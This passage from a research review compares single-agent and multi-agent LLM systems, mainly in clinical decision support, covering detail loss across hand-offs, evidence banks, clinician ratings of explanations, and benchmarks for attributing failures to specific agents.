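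The full set did badly partly because each line began with the names of the agents who had stated it, and the model gave extra weight to facts with many names. A fact had many names only because the researchers had given it to every agent, so the names added no evidence. Removing them raised the accuracy of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 72.8% to 97.2% in the same kind of task. Something similar could easily happen in a hospital. If the referring doctor's suspicion of pneumonia appears on the scan request, in the note and in a comment on the blood form, three specialists may report it, and the orchestrator may treat one opinion as three.

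The scoring counts every fact equally, but facts in real evidence rarely matter equally. One line about amiodarone can outweigh several unremarkable findings. So a designer can't use the experiment to decide how many details a medical synthesis should keep. The experiment does show that neither "keep what is rare" nor "keep what is relevant" is a safe instruction by itself.

When Imel and colleagues let agents talk freely on the 65 pooled-information tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado, most of the information loss happened before any summary. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, though this count used text matching, which would miss paraphrases. A model that read the whole discussion chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a model with no notes and 89.7% for one with every fact. A better synthesis couldn't have made up for what those discussions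 left out. Specialists that must file a report before anyone discusses the case should lose much less information.

### Loss on the way down

The orchestrator can also leave things out when it writes the specialists' assignments. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a test of whether models can build working AI agents for businesses. In its system, an orchestrator interviews a simulated client and delegates the programming to a second agent, which receives only what the orchestrator writes to it.

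The orchestrator's instructions stated that documents would arrive in a field called "file_data". In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), it never passed that name on. Only three of the seven tasks involved attached documents, and among those the rate was 23%. In one build of a contract-review product, the programming agent guessed the names "content", "data" and "b64", and the finished product never received a contract. On that task, builds with this kind of loss averaged 0.18, and the others averaged 0.44.

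These figures include much stronger models than the four in the previous benchmark:

| Model | Builds that lost the field name |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 |

The best models no longer seem to make this mistake, but a field name is easy to pass on because it is short, exact and obviously necessary. The audit covers only losses that a program can find by searching for a literal name. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the orchestrator also fails to pass on business rules and the client's answers, which are harder to count. They plan to give the programming agent the specification as a file so that no agent has to paraphrase it, but they haven't tested this.

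In the amiodarone case, suppose the orchestrator asks the note specialist to "summarise the cardiac history" without mentioning that the patient is breathless. The specialist's report may omit amiodarone as a result, and someone reading the trace may blame the specialist for a mistake caused by the orchestrator's poor assignment.

### How losses compound

Suppose each step keeps a given detail with probability r. If the steps are independent, the chance that the detail survives n of them is

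R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Mazumder and colleagues report how often a label disappeared at a single hand-off, which allows a rough estimate of the loss across several. In a hypothetical hospital system, one agent extracts the drug list, a second condenses it, a third writes the cardiology report, and the orchestrator merges that report with the others. The detail must pass through two ordinary hand-offs and one merge. The table uses the rates from chains for the ordinary hand-offs and the rate from converging graphs for the merge.

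| Model | Kept at an ordinary hand-off | Kept at a merge | One detail survives all three | Two details both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 84% | 79% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92% | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 84% | 67% | 47% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 35% | 13% | 2% |

The last column matters most for joint evidence, because a diagnosis of drug injury needs both the shadows and the drug. Even the best of these models would pass on both only about five times in eight, although it loses just 3% at an ordinary hand-off.

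The independence assumption is crude because two details in the same sentence tend to survive or disappear together, and an orchestrator is less likely to drop a detail that another report makes obviously important. The merge rate is also an average over every hand-off in the converging graphs, so the loss at the merge itself may be higher. Still, the arithmetic suggests that each extra layer of summarising loses some detail, so it's better to send the specialists' reports straight to the orchestrator. It also suggests that a second route helps a lot. If the drug's name travels by two independent paths, each with a 79% chance of success, it arrives 96% of the time.

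### Keeping the reports, and an evidence bank

The easiest remedy is to store the original reports beside the synthesis. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) distinguishes summarizing after archiving the original, which keeps the details retrievable, from replacing the original with a summary, which destroys them. The paper's argument is conceptual and has no experiments, but this point hardly needs them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trace format suited to this remedy, which records each agent's returned result and the orchestrator's combination of results as separate events.

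Storing the reports makes an omission recoverable but no less likely, and a confident synthesis about pneumonia gives the doctor no reason to check them. If every finding has an identifier, software can list the findings that the synthesis never cites below the text. Koh and colleagues compute this sort of coverage for CHORAL, with and without its orchestrator. The list will include plenty of justified omissions, but a doctor can scan ten short lines much faster than four reports.

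An *evidence bank* gathers the evidence for the synthesis into one structured collection. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built one because they expected free-form writing to preserve only part of the evidence. For questions with fixed answer options, their system, FetUSAgents, collects a structured version of the question, the answers and reasons of five "voter" agents, measurements from specialised image tools, and passages from medical guidelines. A separate agent then writes the report from this collection.

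Without the bank, the average score for report quality fell from 1.14 to 1.08, where GPT-5.4 working alone scores 1. This is weak evidence that the bank improves retention. A language model graded the reports on accuracy, completeness, reasoning, style and overall quality, but the researchers give only the combined score. The test covered three tasks, and about two-thirds of the gain came from one, measuring head circumference. Removing the bank also took away the writer's access to the consolidated evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that a bank works better than forwarding the original reports.

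A final report can omit information that the bank stores. One of the system's own reports includes an estimate of the size of a fetal stomach and notes that four of the five experts favoured the same range. It omits the fifth expert's answer and reasoning, even though the bank stores both.

### Dissent and review

A designer could require the synthesis to include a dissent section that lists every finding against the conclusion, the report it came from, and why the orchestrator set it aside. For a diagnosis of pneumonia, the section would have to mention the blood tests without clear signs of infection and the patient's year on amiodarone. Unlike a general instruction to be thorough, this requirement gives readers something specific to check. If the section reads "none" but a report contains a contrary finding, the synthesis is wrong.

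An instruction alone may not help much, at least with small models. Imel and colleagues tested summaries written by a model that was told to keep every distinct piece of evidence, along with any uncertainty and disagreement. With Qwen2.5-7B, decisions based on these summaries were 72.0% correct, almost as good as with all the facts. With Llama-3.1-8B they were 58.7% correct, worse than the 63.4% from facts picked at random. Mazumder and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which the merging agent must repeat each constraint it received, but they leave testing it to future work. The dissent section should also describe the disagreement rather than count votes, because models easily mistake repetition for evidence.

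*Consilience* (2026) intervenes earlier, during the agents' discussion. A controller decides whether to ask for missing evidence, clarify a disagreement or challenge an unsupported conclusion before the group agrees. This targets facts that no agent has mentioned, so it mainly improves sufficiency. An orchestrator could still leave those facts out of the synthesis.

The last remedy is to send the draft synthesis back to the specialists. To catch omissions, a reviewer has to start from each finding and look for it in the draft, and the specialist that wrote the finding is an obvious choice. The review in ATRIA catches additions instead, because an agent starts from each sentence of the draft and looks for support in the stored evidence. Seeing the draft also gives the specialists new information. A note specialist that reads "patchy shadows in both lungs, most likely pneumonia" has a good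 reason to point out the amiodarone.

Asking specialists to review the synthesis carries two risks. They may object to every omission, making the synthesis too long to be useful, or they may accept the orchestrator's mistake. In a separate set of tasks, Mazumder and colleagues planted a false statement with one agent. The share of the other agents' responses that treated it as true ranged from 17.7% for GPT 4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. A system should therefore store the original reports before the review and ask each specialist a narrow question, such as "Which of your findings are missing, and would any of them change the conclusion?" To test this remedy fairly, researchers could plant a decisive finding in one report and count how often the final text includes it, with and without the review.

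### Does a single agent omit less?

A single agent has no reports to compress, so it can't lose a detail between report and synthesis. Srivastava and colleagues offer some evidence that this helps. They also ran Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where the agent that writes the code can read the specification file directly. The models read the attachments in all 18 builds, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had each lost the field name four times when an orchestrator delegated the work. The comparison isn't matched, since the tools differ in other ways and Claude Code used more computation, but removing the hand-off is the most natural explanation for this difference.

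A model that has everything in one context can still neglect part of it. In the experiment by Imel and colleagues, the model that received all twelve facts worked much as a single agent would. When the useful facts were the rare ones, it gave them too little weight and chose correctly only 54.4% of the time. A single agent that diagnoses pneumonia may likewise have the word "amiodarone" in its context and never mention it.

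An omission by a single agent would be harder for an auditor to study. With specialists, the reports list the details against which the synthesis can be measured. A single agent produces no such list, so its retention is undefined. The auditor can compare its answer with a text note line by line, but for an image has to ask a radiologist what the scan shows. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the model failed to detect a small shadow or detected it and left it out as unimportant. A specialist's report would show which had happened.

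To compare the two designs fairly, researchers would have experts list the decision-relevant findings in each case from the raw inputs, then count how many appear in each design's final text. A single agent might well do better than an orchestrator on that measure, particularly with short files and a strong model. People may count more omissions in a specialist system partly because they can see what it left out, which is harder to do with a single agent.

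## Direct comparisons of explanation quality

A few research teams have directly compared explanations from single-agent and multi-agent systems, either by asking experts to rate them or by measuring how much of the evidence each explanation cites.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a hospital shows its doctors two explanations of the amiodarone case, one a single agent's answer and the other a synthesis accompanied by three specialist agents' reports, and most of the doctors prefer the one with the reports. They may just be responding to a better model or a clearer screen, unless the comparison controls for both.

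The doctors also shouldn't know which design produced what they are reading, because a "team of specialists" may sound more trustworthy than one model. Software can easily hide the design in the final texts by putting both answers into the same format. The full records can't be disguised this way, because doctors would recognise the three separate reports, and removing those reports would leave nothing to test. The hospital therefore needs a blind experiment on the final texts and an open one on the full records. The open one also needs a measure that depends less on the doctors' impressions.

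Researchers could also measure how well each explanation helps doctors detect errors. They could take 40 cases and plant a mistake in half of them, for example by changing "patchy shadows" to "clear lungs" in both the image specialist's report and the single agent's answer, then ask doctors whether each explanation is sound. They would have to count false alarms too, because any record that makes doctors suspicious will help them catch mistakes.

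Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors with the specialist reports catch 16 of the 20 planted mistakes but also reject 8 of the 20 sound explanations, while doctors with the single agent's answer catch 12 and reject 2. The doctors with the reports catch more mistakes but judge only 28 of the 40 cases correctly, compared with 30 for the doctors with the single agent's answer.

Ratings are useful because doctors won't open a record they find unreadable, but a doctor can like an explanation and still miss its mistakes.

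### CHORAL's pipeline

Koh and colleagues published an unusually careful comparison in November 2026, using CHORAL, their system for psychiatric follow-up. Patients often go weeks between appointments, and data from their phones can show what changed in the meantime. In interviews, 12 psychiatrists described considering a change such as reduced activity from several angles before deciding what it meant. CHORAL imitates this in five steps:

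1. A patient agent turns phone data and questionnaire answers into one description of how the patient is changing. It compares the last seven days with the 28 days before them and with the patient's longer history, and it labels each item of evidence.
2. Four agents, for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, each predict whether the patient's problems in that area will be high or low two weeks later. They list the evidence for and against.
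3. If an agent predicts a change from the patient's current state, it asks for more evidence. An ordinary program looks this up, and the agent revises its appraisal once. Questions that the data can't answer, such as why a patient stopped going out, go to the clinician.
4. The orchestrator combines the four appraisals and lists the claims it has made about each area.
5. Each agent marks the claims about its own area as confirmed, partly supported or ruled out, and the orchestrator revises the synthesis. This can happen up to three times.

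The agents divide the work by symptom rather than by modality, so the comparison can't show whether using a separate agent for each modality improves explanations.

The single-agent baseline is strong. It uses the same model as CHORAL, GPT-5 mini, and receives the same description, background knowledge and output requirements, along with a similar memory of earlier predictions. It writes all four appraisals and the synthesis in one generation, without CHORAL's extra retrieval or review. The main mismatch is in computation, as CHORAL used an average of 392,000 tokens per case, about five times the single agent's 77,000.

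### More evidence cited

Koh and colleagues tested both versions on data from 74 college students. Ten weekly predictions for each student in four areas gave 2,960 predictions. They also removed parts of CHORAL one at a time:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Evidence coverage | Invalid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.639 | 70.1% | 0.0112% |
| CHORAL without orchestrator | 0.657 | 93.8% | 0.0035% |
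| CHORAL without memory | 0.641 | 88.7% | 0% |
| CHORAL without extra retrieval | 0.640 | 87.4% | 0% |
| Full CHORAL | 0.673 | 89.2% | 0.0031% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of high states and the share of low states that the system predicted correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. CHORAL did better than the single agent but no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change, which scored 0.672. That rule can never predict a deterioration, whereas CHORAL predicted 118 of the 295 that occurred and the single agent predicted 104.

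*Evidence coverage* is the share of available data types that the final output cites at least once. There are seven types, including activity, location, phone use and sleep. In a week with data of every type, the percentages correspond to about five cited types for the single agent and just over six for CHORAL.

The version without extra retrieval is almost exactly as accurate as the single agent, but its coverage is 17 points higher. The broader citation therefore doesn't depend on the retrieval step. It probably comes from having four appraisals, each with its own list of evidence. Citing more evidence didn't, by itself, make the predictions more accurate.

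Coverage also favors specialists. Without the orchestrator, the output is four appraisals placed one after another, so each type of data has four chances to appear. Adding the orchestrator lowers coverage by 4.6 points. Koh and colleagues interpret this as a more selective synthesis, but it could also be a loss of useful detail. Coverage can't show which, because a passing mention of sleep counts as much as a conclusion based on it.

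CHORAL and the single agent made different kinds of citation errors. CHORAL sometimes shortened the label SOCIAL to SOC, but the evidence existed and the agent had reported it correctly. The single agent cited items that didn't exist, such as the tenth entry in a list of four. A clinician could recover from CHORAL's mistake much more easily, but these errors were too rare to be a strong reason to prefer specialist agents.

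### What 22 clinicians thought

Koh and colleagues then recruited 22 psychiatry clinicians, 14 of them still in training. Each reviewed four cases, two from each version, and answered 13 questions about each case on a seven-point scale. Four questions showed a significant difference after a correction for testing several at once. The table gives those four and three others:

| The clinician could, or agreed that | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant difference |
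|---|---|---|---|
| Identify disagreements or alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Find what to challenge in a judgement | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Tell what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| The evidence helped to appraise the judgement | 4.75 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Trace the judgement to data and findings | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
| Decide which concerns to prioritise | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |
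| The amount and organisation of information suited practice | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |

The gain in traceability, the usual argument for specialists, was small and uncertain. With only 22 clinicians, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But traceability was already one of the single agent's best scores, probably because its statements carried the same evidence labels. Much of the traceability that people attribute to specialists seems to come from these labels.

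The clearest gain was in noticing other ways to interpret the evidence. Some of this gain was almost guaranteed, because CHORAL's dashboard lists where the agents disagreed with the synthesis, and the single agent's dashboard has nothing comparable. The list exaggerates the conflict a little, because it labels a claim "disagree" even when an agent only wanted it qualified.

The interviews suggest that the disagreements were still useful. One clinician went back to the patient's data to decide which interpretation was better supported. Another said that CHORAL provided "something concrete to challenge", whereas the single agent had left only a vague sense of doubt.

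Clinicians also complained about the length. One "probably wouldn't read the whole deliberation from top to bottom", and another said that several extra paragraphs of reasoning made the main point hard to find. They preferred to use CHORAL before an appointment rather than during it, and to read only the disagreements, revisions and unresolved questions.

Ratings can mislead because a long record can reassure people who haven't read it. One psychiatrist who wouldn't read every exchange between the agents still felt more comfortable "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". Koh and colleagues caution that all the agents run on the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

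The study didn't measure whether clinicians found mistakes, although both systems made many. When CHORAL warned that a low state would become high, it was right 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the single agent. The researchers had the true outcomes and withheld them from the clinicians, so they could have asked each clinician for a prediction before and after reading the explanation, and checked which system's explanations improved the predictions more.

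The clinicians could also tell the two versions apart. Koh and colleagues point out that they compared whole systems, so the ratings reflect the retrieval, the review and the dashboard as well as the separate agents. A useful control would be a single agent that criticises its own draft and displays the criticisms in the same kind of view. If clinicians rated it as highly as CHORAL, a hospital could get the same benefit without separate agents.

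It's also unclear whether specialists divided by modality would produce the same benefit. CHORAL's agents disagree because they interpret the same evidence from different perspectives. An image specialist and a note specialist describe different evidence, so they have less to disagree about. For the amiodarone patient, a closer equivalent to CHORAL would have one agent argue for infection and another for drug injury, both using all three reports.

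### Vivaldi and the effect of the model

In March 2026, Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*, reported that the better design depends on the model. Their system, Vivaldi, explains the vital signs of emergency patients, such as heart rate and blood pressure. It divides the work by role:

- The *triage agent* calculates standard warning scores with ordinary code and adjusts the normal ranges to the patient's history, for example for long-standing high blood pressure.
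- The *doctor agent* proposes diagnoses and requests calculations and charts.
- The *consultant agent* criticises the doctor's analysis and suggests dangers it may have missed.
- The *coder agent* writes and runs the programs for the calculations and charts.
- The *synthesizer agent* writes the final explanation, with instructions to keep the doctor's decisions unless they are obviously inconsistent.

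The doctor, consultant and coder work for up to three rounds, and the doctor keeps only the three most relevant charts. An orchestrator passes information between the agents through a shared memory. In the single-agent version, the same model receives the patient's data in one prompt and does all the calculations without tools.

Six medical experts, mostly from emergency and internal medicine, wrote 109 reviews of explanations from five models. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 formed the "thinking" group, which reasons at length before answering. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and the medical model MedGemma 27B formed the other group. (GPT-5.2 can also reason at length, so its place there presumably reflects the settings.) The experts answered yes, partially or no to each question, which counted as 100, 50 or 0:

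| Question | Thinking models, single agent | Thinking models, Vivaldi | Other models, single agent | Other models, Vivaldi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the facts correct? | 88.6 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Do the data support the conclusions? | 93.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 96.2 |
| Is it relevant to this patient? | 95.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Is it safe to rely on? | 90.9 | 83.3 | 90.7 | 93.6 |

Vivaldi raised the average score on every measure for the non-thinking models and lowered it for the thinking models. MedGemma gained 11.2 points for both relevance and support, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 17.2 points for relevance. The benefits weren't limited to small models, since GPT-5.2 gained 7.1 points for relevance, though it lost about a point for factual accuracy.

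These averages come from only about 22 reviews of single-agent explanations from thinking models and 21 of Vivaldi's, calculated from the percentages. With so few reviews, the 14.5-point drop in relevance equals about three more "no" answers or six more "partially" answers. Its standard error is roughly 7 points even if the reviews are independent, which they aren't, because the same six people wrote them. The pattern is plausible but could easily change in a larger study.

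Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that thinking models already break a problem into steps, so an external structure distracts them. Vivaldi's instructions could also be the cause, since they tell the doctor agent to look for exhaustive evidence and to request advanced analyses instead of simple plots. A strong model may follow them thoroughly and produce a lot of material that an emergency doctor doesn't need. If so, shorter instructions might fix the problem without removing any agents.

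With the thinking models, Vivaldi was slightly better at judging how urgently patients needed care, raising the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 61.0 to 64.6, but the experts rated its explanations lower. A hospital that chose a design by its triage accuracy could therefore end up with worse explanations.

The two versions used the same models but differed in their tools, instructions and computation. Vivaldi used 13 to 38 times as many tokens. With GPT-5.2, much of the extra work came from retries after the model wrote "≤" instead of "<=" in its Python code.

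Some of the improvement also comes from the tools. Vivaldi's error in average blood pressure fell to zero because code did the arithmetic, and a single agent could use the same code. A better control would give the single agent the finished calculations and then compare the explanations.

The experts reviewed the explanations anonymously, but Gabrielli and colleagues don't describe hiding which design had produced each one. The experts also judged factual accuracy case by case, which is closer to error detection than CHORAL's questionnaire. But without planted mistakes, a high score can mean either that an explanation was correct or that the expert missed its errors.

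### One agent for each modality

CHORAL and Vivaldi do not show whether dividing the work by modality improves explanations. The closest case is MAMMQA, a three-stage system for answering questions about text, tables and images (Anvekar, Rajput et al., 2025, *Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering*).

First, one expert agent per modality extracts the information relevant to the question, without trying to answer it. Next, three synthesis agents each receive one expert's findings together with the raw data from the other two modalities, and each writes a complete answer. Finally, an aggregator reads the three answers and their reasoning, but not the raw data. If two answers agree and have clear reasoning, it adopts that answer. If only one agent is confident and its answer is well supported, it adopts that one. If all three differ, it chooses the most convincing.

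For the amiodarone patient, one synthesis agent would combine the image expert's description with the original blood table and note. Another would combine the note expert's findings with the original images and blood table, and the third would combine the blood expert's findings with the original images and note. Each agent would have information from all three modalities, so the system would have three chances to connect the drug to the shadows.

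But the second stage removes the first stage's isolation, because a synthesis agent can examine the images after reading "amiodarone for one year".

Anvekar and colleagues measured accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, MAMMQA answered 76.4% of questions correctly on the MultimodalQA benchmark, compared with 64.6% for a single model that reasoned step by step. Another experiment tested the effect of specialization more directly by replacing the separate experts with one general expert, and accuracy fell for all three models on both datasets.

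However, those results are weak evidence that separate experts help. Scores fell by exactly 4.20 points in four of the six comparisons, and by 14.20 and 24.20 points in the other two, a pattern that separate measurements would be unlikely to produce. The model names also don't match those beside the same scores in the main results.

On the ManyModalQA benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 58.9% of questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning when it had the text, tables and images, and 61.5% when it had none of them. Since the model did just as well without the evidence, its explanations are unlikely to be a reliable guide to how it used that evidence.

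In the other test, Anvekar and colleagues shuffled the text. MAMMQA's accuracy on MultimodalQA fell from 67.6% to 5.9%, while that of a single model working from captions fell from 61.5% to 37.5%. They see MAMMQA's larger drop as a strength, because a system that relies on its evidence should decline to answer when that evidence makes no sense.

Whether declining to answer is sensible depends on what was shuffled. One passage describes moving sentences or paragraphs, and another describes moving individual words. Scrambling the words destroys the meaning, so declining is sensible. Moving whole sentences leaves most facts intact, so a system that then fails on nearly every question is fragile. The accuracy scores also don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

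More promisingly, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.6% when the aggregator no longer received the original question. Without the question, it has less opportunity to guess from general knowledge and has to work from the other agents' reports. This could give the reports more influence over the final answers as well as improve accuracy, but confirming it would require editing the reports and checking whether the final answers change.

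Anvekar and colleagues describe MAMMQA as transparent and interpretable, but nobody rated its explanations. One of their own examples shows why ratings are needed. The system receives a picture of a frog, a dolphin and a bird, with a caption that says only that the animals live in different habitats. Asked which animal is a mammal, it correctly answers "dolphin", but its trace attributes "live birth" to the picture and "warm-blooded" to the text. The picture doesn't show live birth and the caption doesn't mention warm blood, so both facts must come from the model's training.

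The trace is short, readable and divided by source, and its answer is right, but neither source supports the statement attributed to it. A rater would find this by comparing each statement with its source, but one who looked only at clarity might give the trace full marks.

### Specialists or better instructions?

Specialist systems usually have longer and more detailed instructions than the single agents they are compared with. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of the design and the instructions separately. Its system looks for seven signs, such as a stiff neck or a sudden, severe onset, that a headache has a dangerous cause. An orchestrator reads the written case and sends it to the relevant specialist agents, each of which checks for one sign.

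They tested both designs with brief questions ("Does this patient have a thunderclap headache?") and with instructions that included definitions and criteria from clinical guidelines. The F1 scores on 90 cases were:

| Model | Single agent, brief | Single agent, guidelines | Specialists, brief | Specialists, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
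| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |
| Average | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.578 |

Specialists did worse than a single agent for every model except Qwen-30b when given brief questions, but better for every model when given guidelines. The guidelines raised the specialists' average by 0.109 and slightly lowered the single agent's. This is probably because each specialist applied only one set of criteria, while the single agent had to apply all seven at once.

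Specialists would have appeared harmful if the experiment had used only brief questions, and helpful if it had used only guidelines. The most practical comparison gives each design the instructions that suit it best. In that comparison, specialists with guidelines outperform a single agent with brief questions by 0.044 on average, although the single agent still does better with Llama-3.1-8b.

If only the specialist agents are told to quote evidence and list uncertainties, raters may also credit the multi-agent design for improvements that came from those instructions. CHORAL largely avoids this problem because its single agent had very similar requirements, but Vivaldi doesn't.

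Wu and colleagues conclude that their system is more transparent because each specialist agent gives a reason for its answer. However, the two headache specialists on the team labelled the warning signs in the cases and didn't rate the system's reasons. The cases were text only, and the models were fairly small (8 to 30 billion parameters).

Essay grading shows a similar effect with a stronger model. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, used GPT-5.1 to grade 450 school essays. In the specialist version, separate agents judged content, structure and language, and a "chairman" agent set the final grade. Adding two example essays for each grade raised agreement with human graders by about 26% in both this version and the single-agent one. With those examples, the specialist version's advantage was only about 4%.

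The specialists correctly graded 22 of the 30 weakest essays, compared with 14 for the single agent. But the chairman had to give an essay the lowest grade if any specialist did. The single agent had the grading criteria but not this rule, so the rule may explain much of the difference.

Idowu and Almasoud list better interpretability among the advantages of specialist agents, because a student could receive separate comments on content, structure and language. They acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the quality or usefulness of those comments. A single agent could also comment separately on all three, but they asked theirs only for one grade and a rationale.

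Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured interpretability in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*. Their system estimates the severity of depression from interview transcripts. One agent extracts symptoms, another retrieves psychiatric criteria, a third reasons about the case, and an audit agent checks the result. The interpretability score was 61.5% for a single model that answered directly, 74.2% for one that reasoned step by step, and 91.3% for the multi-agent system.

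This looks like the strongest result in favour of multiple agents, but it is difficult to interpret. Ye and colleagues say they manually reviewed some of the cases, but not how many people did so, what expertise the reviewers had or whether they knew which system they were judging. Explanations also earned credit for referring to retrieved psychiatric knowledge, and the single agent had no retrieval, so part of the gap came from how the score was defined. A single agent with the same psychiatric criteria in its context could have cited them too, but the study didn't include one.

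## Finding which agent made the error

Even if doctors rate specialist reports no higher than a single agent's answer, the reports could still help after a wrong diagnosis. An engineer would find the bad report in the trace and fix the agent that wrote it. Researchers call the search for the faulty agent *failure attribution*, and several teams have measured how well language models can do it.

The task is to name the agent responsible for a failed run and the *decisive step*, which is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵢ be the run that would follow if someone corrected step i and let the later steps unfold again. The decisive step is

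i\* = min{i : Z(τᵢ) = 0},

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step i\*. So an agent can write something false without being responsible, for example because a later agent corrected it.

### Accurate reports, wrong diagnosis

Suppose the specialist system tells the amiodarone patient's doctor that the most likely diagnosis is pneumonia. The blood report, "no clear sign of infection", is accurate and complete. Changing any of four other steps might have saved the diagnosis:

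| Step | Agent | Output | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | "Summarise the cardiac history" | Ask for every drug the patient takes |
| 2 | Image specialist | "Patchy shadows in both lungs" | Add that drug reactions can look like this |
| 3 | Note specialist | "Irregular heartbeat, on treatment" | Name the drug |
| 4 | Orchestrator | "Most likely pneumonia" | Ask what the treatment is before answering |

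Both reports in the table are also accurate, so an engineer can't find the error by looking for a false report. If the orchestrator could have prevented the failure by asking for the drugs, step 1 is the error under the definition, because it came first. Blaming step 1 is a little unfair, since with hindsight someone can nearly always think of a better first instruction. It may also be less useful than blaming step 3, because an engineer could prevent many similar failures by telling the note specialist to always list the drugs.

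In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later agent that was supposed to catch the mistake but missed it, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under this rule, the blame moves from step 1 to step 4 if the orchestrator is supposed to check the reports for gaps. The choice of rule can also change which agent is blamed. If an image specialist invents a shadow and a reviewer approves it, the specialist is at fault under the first rule and the reviewer under the second.

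*DoVer* (2025), a debugging method, found that several different interventions could each repair the same failed run. Its developers conclude that naming one agent or one step is often the wrong question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models score badly on attribution partly because most benchmarks accept only one answer, and offers a benchmark of 289 runs that allows several. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, the experts agreed only partly. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

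### The first benchmark

Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs on general assistant tasks. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 from teams that a program assembled. Experts discussed each run until they agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason.

The original experiments gave a language model the log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. Liao and colleagues list these accuracies beside those of random guessing and of their own method, which they published in October 2026:

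| Method | Hand-designed teams: agent | Hand-designed teams: step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| Error-propagation method | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

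A model given the whole log named the right agent about half the time but hardly ever found the step where the error occurred. For the automatically assembled teams, all three original methods found that step less often than guessing would.

### Logs without inputs

The scores are low partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from those logs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete records, including prompts, messages between agents and tool results. Each run also comes with a copy of the system that an engineer can restart.

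With the complete record and the correct answer to the task, the best trace-reading method tested identified the agent that made the error in 65.9% of runs and the step where it occurred in 30.3%. Without the inputs, these rates fell to 56% and 19%. Restarting the system to test the suspected steps raised step accuracy to only 33.3%. Without the correct answer, which a doctor reading a diagnosis doesn't have, the method identified the step in 26.1% of runs.

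A hospital that stores only the specialists' reports would therefore have a poor record for finding errors. It needs the orchestrator's assignments as well.

In multimodal systems, the missing input is often an image. *Fine-MFA* (2026) collected 270 failed runs by agents that control computers or act in simulated physical environments. In 145 of them, text alone wasn't enough to attribute the failure. An agent's description of an object shows what the agent took it to be, so the engineer needs the original image to check the description.

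### Following an error backwards

A wrong final answer is easy to notice, but the step that caused it may have looked reasonable at the time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, point out that its consequences may emerge only several steps later. The method by Liao and colleagues tries to separate the cause from these later symptoms in five stages:

1. It works out from the question what a correct answer would need, and finds the step where the failure became visible.
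2. It turns the log into a graph that links each piece of information to the later steps that used it.
3. It follows these links back from the failure. It then goes through the connected steps in order and marks where an error started, spread, changed or disappeared. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It keeps up to two suspects from the error paths and two from the loops.
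5. It asks a language model which repair would most likely have saved the run.

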